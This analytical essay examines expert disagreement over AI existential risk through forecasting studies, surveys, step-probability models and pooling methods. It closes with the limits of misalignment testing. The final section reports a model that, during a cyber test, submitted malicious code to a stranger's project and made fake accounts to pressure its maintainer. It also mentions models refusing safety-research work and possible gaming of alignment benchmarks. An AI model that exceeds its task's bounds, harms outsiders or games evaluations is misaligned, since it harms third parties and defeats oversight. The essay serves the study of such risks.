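People might disagree about these threats because they have never properly heard the other side. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists with good knowledge of AI.

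The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on a private forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

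| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outthinks humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
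| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the concerned participants and the sceptics barely narrowed, and the debate may explain little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

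The two groups do not seem to disagree mainly because they misunderstand each other. In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own. A reader of the institute's summary noticed one exception. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. The concerned group's own list included the reverse argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics' account of that group's views left it out. Whether survival or extinction is treated as the default matters a great deal to anyone who multiplies the probabilities of separate steps, because an outcome that depends on a long chain of uncertain steps will look unlikely.

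Adversarial collaborations on other subjects rarely end with participants clearly switching sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars it covers described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that fit neither category.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Finding one would worry the sceptics, who wanted to see real demonstrations before giving much weight to theory. If none were found, the concerned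 group would be reassured, because several more years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

Yet for a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, roughly 5%. This is partly because a consistent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who now says 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or more, since a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1% to that average. Very low estimates leave little room for expected change, although an unlikely discovery could still change them greatly.

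The groups also differed on which evidence would be most informative. For the concerned group, the most informative questions were about alignment research, while for the sceptics they were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The groups could also interpret the same result differently. If told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a trivial incident that technically met the definition. This is a serious obstacle to diagnosis, because assessors who agreed in advance on a warning sign could still disagree about whether they had seen it.

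### A disagreement about time

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the longest period, the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of at least one severe outcome from AI in that time at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most mental work by 2100. But their estimates of when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world differed by 405 years.

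Much of the dispute is therefore about speed. In START's terms, both groups see a seriously injured patient but disagree over whether the tag should be red or yellow. That disagreement matters because the tags are meant to show urgency. However, it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the longer period, because the thousand-year question also counted disasters milder than extinction. Someone could expect AI to make people miserable for centuries and still think extinction very unlikely.

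Besides speed, the groups differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how well society would respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The last of these explains only part of the gap between their estimates. When the question changed from existential catastrophe to the death of over 60% of humanity, the ratio of the concerned group's median to the sceptics' fell from about 170 to 32, but the difference in percentage points grew.

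The Forecasting Research Institute attributed these differences to two views of how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader suggested that this trust might come from the position the group was defending rather than from temperament, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when one side has to make them.

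The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the project cannot show how common either view is. It also ran in the spring of 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that the sceptics might now give a date much earlier than 2450. Final estimates varied widely within each group, from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned. The most worried sceptic was far closer to the least worried member of the concerned group than to most other sceptics.

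### Tools or agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the source of the disagreement among AI researchers. The 111 respondents, most of them academics, rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to follow two patterns. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool were more likely to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

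If the tool view is correct, it undermines the case for a takeover but does little to weaken the case for the other three threat models, because a perfectly obedient tool could still help someone make a pathogen or run a dictatorship. A researcher could therefore reject the takeover scenario, the best-known story about extinction, and still have good reason to fear a catastrophe.

The labels also make the patterns sound more clear-cut than they are. Although 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Field's diagram of the two patterns links statements whose correlation is 0.25 or higher. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The diagram leaves out the statements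 with weaker correlations, which makes the division look sharper.

Field attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to differences in knowledge. The survey found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. It also reported that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the paper's own table contradicts that figure. In the table, 63% had either never heard of the idea or only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it. On either figure, many experts were judging the takeover argument without knowing one of its main premises.

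Field's sample makes it hard to rule out the reverse explanation, that people who already fear AI take up safety research and learn its vocabulary there. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single Cambridge fellowship with which Field was affiliated. About 90% of the 1,090 people invited did not reply. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, which a sceptic could just as easily use to explain their fear.

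The adversarial collaboration is a better test of whether knowing more makes people more concerned. Its sceptics read the main arguments, questioned specialists and could restate the case for alarm, but their median risk estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Newcomers may respond differently, as many did at the Harvard book talk. Explaining instrumental convergence to every AI researcher might change some minds, but probably would not produce agreement.

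### Ranking 24 risks

Even if experts cannot agree on how AI would end humanity, they might still agree on which risks to deal with first. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answered anonymously, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

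These five risks had the highest average severity if nobody takes new precautions:

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
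| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The first- and fifth-ranked threats are 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale. Their estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but the intervals overlap. If the groups of raters are treated as independent, the 4.9-point lead of dangerous capabilities over competitive dynamics has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 12 points, so a different sample of experts could have reversed the order. The 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information has an interval of about 2 to 15 points, but this somewhat overstates the evidence for a difference because the gap is the largest of ten possible comparisons. The intervals also show only how precisely the study estimated the averages, not how much individual experts agree. Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" over how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

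Summaries of the study list different risks. The abstract names all five, while the executive summary names four and omits competitive dynamics, although no risk scored higher. A heading on the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, names only three and omits power centralisation, which was 0.02 points behind.

The list also depends on the measure used. AI misalignment, the category closest to a takeover, is not among the five. Yet experts gave it a 9% chance of catastrophic harm with precautions in place, 8 points lower than without them (implying about 17%). That is higher than the figure for false information and about the same as for competitive dynamics. A government would rank false information above misalignment if it cares about average harm, but below it if it cares about the worst outcomes.

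More raters would narrow the intervals, but three other problems would remain. First, experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had a different panel, of between 34 and 163 people. If specialists in one risk are more easily alarmed than specialists in another, their risk will place higher in the ranking even if it is no worse.

The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or failure, so it includes parts of both the misuse and the takeover models. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI that helps make a bioweapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. Competitive dynamics is mostly a cause of other harms, because companies and states in a race may release unsafe systems. Ranking it beside weapons therefore compares a cause of harm with a type of harm.

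The most damaging problem for the triage argument is at the top of the scale. Level 5 begins at a million deaths and also includes any "existential threat to humanity", so a disaster that killed one person in 8,000 would get the same score as one that killed everyone. Because the study has no separate class for extinction, its ranking can't support an argument for or against putting extinction first.

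Experts also estimated each risk assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, and the ranking changed again. They gave dangerous capabilities, weapons and environmental harm each about a 12% chance of causing catastrophic harm, while their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the smallest panel in the study.

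The size of each fall does not reliably show where help would do most good, which is what Wilson, the naval surgeon, wanted triage to establish. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics each fell by 10 points, but risks with high starting figures had more room to fall. The study cannot separate this effect from a real belief that precautions would work, and it did not collect views on which precautions those would be.

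One question avoided the problem of separate panels by showing all the experts the full list and asking them to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues picked this format partly because it resembles "governance triage". Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%, so the experts had real preferences, but no risk came near a majority. Only three of the top five matched the severity list, and overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

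The study does support a coarser sorting. Weapons, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation rank near the top for severity, chance of catastrophe and personal concern, and the chance of catastrophe from each stays above 10% with precautions in place. An official could reasonably put all three in one high-priority class, as long as nobody treated the order within it as meaningful.

Experts agreed more about who should act. They rated how responsible general-purpose AI developers are for addressing each of the 24 risks, and for most risks at least 90% of the ratings fell within one point of the median. That median was nearly always "highly" or "primarily" responsible. Precautions built into a single AI model could reduce several of these risks at once, so regulators could require them without first deciding which risk is worst.

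## Can modelling or pooling produce a usable figure?

When experts disagree about the overall risk, researchers have tried to get a better figure by splitting the question into smaller parts, averaging the answers differently, or asking experts how much they do not know. The results are usually easier to examine than a raw guess, but they still depend on guesses about the parts, and sometimes on a choice of formula that changes the answer a hundredfold.

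### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) split one threat model, an AI takeover, into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070. The systems it considers would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They would also make plans and understand how power over people could help them carry out those plans. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the six probabilities.

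The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same steps. Carlsmith reported their medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Step | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
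| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive versions that would seek power | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The table shows that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith over the first three steps. The largest gap is at step 5, where he gave a 40% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power, and they gave 5%. That is a narrower question than "how likely is doom?", and people can study it separately, for instance by asking how a government would regain control of a network that an AI had taken over. Step 6 is partly a question of ethics, so forecasting skill may not help with it.

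Multiplying the step probabilities is less helpful for producing a final figure. When the superforecasters estimated the probability of all six steps together, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. This doesn't prove that any of them was inconsistent, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. But anyone who wants a single number from this group has to choose between 0.2% and 1%.

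Modest changes to each step's probability also compound. Lowering all of Carlsmith's probabilities by 10 percentage points gives a product of 1.6%, while raising them all by 10 points, capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. His own low and high inputs gave about 1% and 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The report still lists the original six probabilities, so readers cannot tell which of them he would raise.

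### Linked steps and missing routes

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct even when the steps influence each other, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, which people may find hard to imagine. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of six steps has an 80% chance of happening in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in would give each step, considered alone, a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 1.6%. The true probability of all six is 13.1%, because each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless and should raise the probabilities of the later steps.

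A long list of steps can also push the answer down if people avoid very high probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 90% will give six near-certain steps a joint probability of at most 53%. To check for this, Carlsmith redid the estimate with three broader steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. He admits that this is a weak check, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six. He adds that a short list can push the answer up by hiding conditions that would all have to hold.

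Even if Carlsmith's probabilities were all correct, their product would cover only part of the existential risk from AI. Somebody might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity rather than any strong incentive, or a system without all of the listed abilities might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out misuse by people and misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. If his probabilities are right, his 5% is therefore a lower bound on existential risk from AI.

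Some reviewers object to the structure itself. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the six steps direct attention to avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration similarly argued that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If catastrophe requires six events with a 50% chance each, its probability is 1.6%, but if survival requires six such events, the probability of catastrophe is 98.4%.

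*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's steps into an interactive computer model. It links the choice of framing to people's wider views. People who expect many developers to race ahead, and think any one of them could cause the disaster, tend to list conditions for survival. Others expect societies to cope, as they have with earlier threats, and list conditions for disaster. The modellers recommend being uncertain about the framing too. A forecaster who took that advice with the 50% inputs would get a figure between 1.6% and 98.4%, depending on how much weight they gave each framing.

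### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival and look for everything that could bring it about. They describe four stories:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
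- Oversight: some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The four stories work like layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of the four failure probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier layers have failed. "Destroyed" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The estimates cover a few thousand years, which makes them hard to compare with Carlsmith's figure, which runs only to 2070.

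Cappelen and his co-authors invent several characters and work out a P(doom) for each. The middle columns give the chance that each layer succeeds.

| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
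| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks any given layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, but thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely. The paper mistakenly applies this second ratio to survival. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. A hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, gets a 32% to 81% chance of destruction, although the paper puts the lower end at 24%.

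From these results Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, and that only someone unreasonably confident in the survival stories could deny it. One of their calculations gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance. Alignment or oversight must then have at least a 75% chance of success to keep the risk below 5%. That sounds demanding, but 5% looks easier to reach when the confidence is spread over all four layers. Giving each layer a 53% chance of success already puts the risk below 5%, and giving each 70% puts it at 0.8%. The argument works against people who call the danger negligible, but a forecaster can get well below 5% without being sure of any layer.

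The layers also affect each other. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. An assessor who estimated the two layers separately would miss that better oversight made a ban less likely.

Omitting a way to survive makes the risk estimates too high, whereas omitting a route to catastrophe from Carlsmith's list makes his 5% too low. For example, adding a fifth survival story with a 50% chance of success would halve every figure in the last column. The paper mentions that there may be other survival stories but leaves readers to add them.

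Cappelen and his co-authors also say that their approach shifts the burden of proof, because sceptics have to explain how humanity would survive. That may improve the debate, but it does not change the probability. The layers are more useful for choosing between policies, since someone who is counting on a ban will want different preparations from someone who trusts oversight.

### Which average?

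Other researchers avoid the steps and look for comparable past events. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects comparisons for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans, including asteroid strikes, product recalls, threatening inventions, and what happened to other animals when a more capable species appeared.

For the last of these, he calculated the share of resources that a newly superintelligent species controls, adjusted to a fifty-year period. The arithmetic mean of his estimates is 5.99% and the geometric mean is 0.0141%, about 425 times lower, though neither is a probability of extinction. The arithmetic and geometric means for the share of other species that die out are 6.69% and 0.524%. Across all his comparisons for extinction within fifty years, they are 3.75% and 0.032%, so the choice of average changes the answer more than a hundredfold.

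The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean uses odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For *n* equally weighted estimates with odds *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the combined odds are (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The largest estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, while a single tiny estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean. Estimates of 10%, 1% and 0.001% have an arithmetic mean of 3.7% and a geometric mean of 0.22%. If the lowest estimate falls to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean stays at 3.7% but the geometric mean drops to 0.01%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next lowest value.

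The arithmetic mean is correct when the estimates are rival accounts of the true risk and each is weighted by the probability that it is right. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should act as if it were about 5%. But one badly founded high estimate can determine the result.

The geometric mean makes more sense when several people judge the same evidence and their errors are roughly multiplicative, with some guessing ten times too high and others ten times too low. Unlike the arithmetic mean, it also gives the same result whether forecasters update on shared news before or after pooling. If everyone learns something that triples their odds, the combined odds triple too. But the geometric mean is sensitive to extreme forecasts, so a forecaster who writes "one in a billion" to mean "very unlikely" will distort it.

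Freitas-Groff's comparisons are closer to rival accounts, which favours the arithmetic mean, but many of them rely on the same evidence. About half of megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans arrived, so one of his estimates is 50%. He also divides this by the eight great ape species, because he knows of no extinctions caused by the other apes, and gets 6.25%. Dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.11%. All three estimates use the same extinctions. They differ in whether they treat AGI as more like a human, a typical ape or a typical primate, and averaging them cannot show which comparison is right.

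Some of the averages are also wrong. For AI's future share of the economy, Freitas-Groff gives an arithmetic mean of 30.5% for estimates whose minimum is 34.3%, which is impossible if the weights sum to one. He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise and offers the results as a starting point. They are useful as one, mainly because they show what someone has to believe to reach a high figure. The human effect on other animals supports real concern, while the record of asteroids and other known extinction threats gives an average of only about 0.005% over fifty years.

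### Does uncertainty make the risk smaller?

One argument for "dissolving" AI risk is that averages obscure how often the estimated risk is low. It starts from Carlsmith's six steps but replaces each single probability with a range of possible values. A computer picks a value for each step at random, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times, and most of the products are small.

Three steps are enough to show why. Suppose each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, so that its average is 50%. There are eight equally likely combinations:

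| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, but seven of the eight combinations are below it, and half are 0.9% or less. One low probability makes the whole product low, and high values elsewhere cannot make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%. Supporters conclude that we probably live in a low-risk world and that a figure such as 12.5% misrepresents our situation.

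When *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* applied this method to Carlsmith's inputs, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75% as the ranges widened. But the mean hardly changed, and the modellers argue that decisions should depend on the mean. If a coin toss determines whether a bridge has a 20% chance of collapsing or none, a driver who cannot see the coin faces a 10% risk, even though there is an even chance that the bridge is safe.

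The effect can also reverse, depending on how the question is framed. If humanity needs three things to go right, and each is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance, there are eight possible combinations. Seven of them give a *worse* chance of survival than the average of all eight, so more uncertainty would seem to make the world more dangerous. The modellers call the paradox an illusion, since being unsure of a risk cannot by itself change its size.

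The method comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when there are so many stars. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that the average number of civilisations can be high even with a good chance that there are none besides our own. A wide spread of uncertainty makes it more likely that the number falls below one, which is what matters for the paradox. But with AI the quantity being estimated is already a probability, so averaging over the uncertainty gives the answer directly.

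The mean has problems of its own. The mean of two multiplied quantities is:

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] × E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much *x* and *y* rise and fall together. It is zero if the answers for different steps are unrelated, which the modellers assume but acknowledge is probably false. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the next, the covariance is positive and the true mean is higher than the model's.

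Randomly mixing experts' answers can also create imaginary experts unlike any real ones. Open Philanthropy asked AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. When each reviewer's probabilities were multiplied together, the median result was 9.15%. In the simulation built from the same reviews, half of the imaginary experts ended up below 1%. One likely cause is that a real reviewer who gave very low answers to several questions lowers only one result, but the simulation spreads those answers among many imaginary experts, where each can lower a different result.

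The ranges show where the risk is concentrated, which the mean does not. In the three-step example, nearly three-quarters of the total risk comes from the one combination where every step is at 90%. Research that could rule out that combination would be very valuable, even though the risk today is still 12.5%. The simulation therefore helps us decide what to study, but it gives no reason to replace 5% with 0.75%.

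### Ignorance and chance

A single probability can hide how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting ignorance separately. He gives the example of a six-sided die on which you have seen one side with a star and two blank sides, but not the other three.

Only one of the die's six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides certainly have no star, so a star is possible on the other four, which gives a Plausibility of 4/6. Someone who assumes that the three hidden sides resemble the three visible ones would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance, and seeing the hidden sides would close it.

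Lohn argues that with AI, most of the uncertainty is about what is on the sides. He mentions a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That frequency was measured, but we still don't know how real crises will develop or how far leaders would follow an AI's advice.

Lohn writes each assessment as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. He calculates probability as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. Two very different experts can then give the same probability:

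| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if ignorance is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |

The first expert knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is a matter of chance, like drawing a heart from a full pack of cards. The second has almost no evidence either way. A government would want to know which expert it was listening to.

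However, the match at 25% depends on Lohn's formula. The second expert's 25% comes from the ratio between two pieces of evidence that together make up only 0.4% of the assessment. It would be just as natural to divide the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, as in the last column, but then the two experts would no longer agree.

Lohn applies the idea to the first estimates from the adversarial collaboration, 0.1% from the sceptics and 25% from the concerned group. The sceptics could have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both would see equally little evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it. This is mathematically possible, but Lohn accepts that the groups' actual arguments suggest different levels of Belief, and nobody had asked them the extra question needed to fill in the triplets.

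### Combining two experts

The brief also shows how to combine experts who conflict. Expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain, and both are certain of no catastrophe for the rest. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The first task is to multiply every pair of positions:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
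- They conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Two standard rules treat the conflict differently. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], with Belief and Plausibility both 4.2%.

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. It assumes that the experts have independent evidence, and here it treats 50% as the neutral point, so both estimates count as evidence against catastrophe. A much lower neutral point would be more sensible for a rare disaster. If both experts had started at 1%, and separate pieces of evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, the correct combined probability would be about 81%.

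Other assumptions about the same two people lead to still more answers:

| What the other 85% and 80% mean | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
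| Certainty of no catastrophe, with both experts judging the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

Logarithmic pooling, in the last row, equals the geometric mean of odds when there is no ignorance. Lohn recommends it for experts who have read the same articles and drawn different conclusions. Most people who estimate AI risk fit that description, so the rules that assume independent evidence would usually be the wrong choice.

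Lohn calls these varied outcomes an important shortcoming. He also warns that experts have less practice estimating Belief than probability, and that both are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Plausibility also has a drawback as a guide to priorities, since a danger nobody has studied would score 100%. He considers clearer communication the main purpose and accuracy secondary.

The combination rules therefore produce no new evidence, and neither does a triplet that an analyst derives from someone's probability, but asking experts directly would. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and to also ask how strong the evidence is for it and how strong it is against it. An expert who answered [0.25, 0.75, 0] would expect further research to change very little. One who answered [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would think that almost everything remained to be learned, and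 a government might reasonably fund the research before relying on the 25% estimate.

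## Is there a validated test for dangerous misalignment?

Experts who admit they know little about AI risk could learn more by examining AI systems directly, as companies and governments already do. Some of their findings are alarming, but nobody has established how often any of their tests misses a dangerously misaligned system or flags a harmless one. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

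### What validation would take

Validating a test for dangerous misalignment would require much the same things Kahn and colleagues had when they evaluated START: a definition of a true case, records showing who met it, and results from real use.

The definition would have to be precise enough for two assessors to apply it the same way. This is harder than defining a red patient, because misalignment is a disposition that may not show until circumstances bring it out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on context. A test could detect the pervasive kind every time and still miss a system that is dangerous only in rare situations. The definition would also have to specify whether a system counts as misaligned if it harms people merely to finish the task it was given.

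Researchers would then need some systems they knew were dangerously misaligned and others they knew were not. It is harder to establish that a system is not. A surgeon can confirm that a patient has no internal bleeding, but an AI system that has never done anything dangerous may not have encountered a situation that would lead it to.

Assessors could examine all the systems without knowing which were misaligned. Researchers could then count the misses and false alarms to calculate the test's sensitivity and specificity for those systems. The results may not carry over to deployment, where people use the system for real work, because some systems behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers may also have trained a system to pass. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report.

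### Watching what a system does

The most direct test is to give a system a chance to misbehave and see what it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but some of the models often refused to do the work. Refusals are hard to score because a model that won't help with safety research could be either overcautious or obstructing it.

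The best-documented case of dangerous conduct came from a test of hacking ability rather than misalignment. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and turned off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

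No misalignment test raised the alarm. As UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then investigated why the model had attacked. During the attack it had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so they tested whether better information would have stopped it. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of its work so far. They took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task in a simulation without internet access or asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

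Once the summary included about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it carried on with the task instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts in the summary. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They point out that such an instruction would normally come from the user or operator, not a summary, so the model may have given it less weight.

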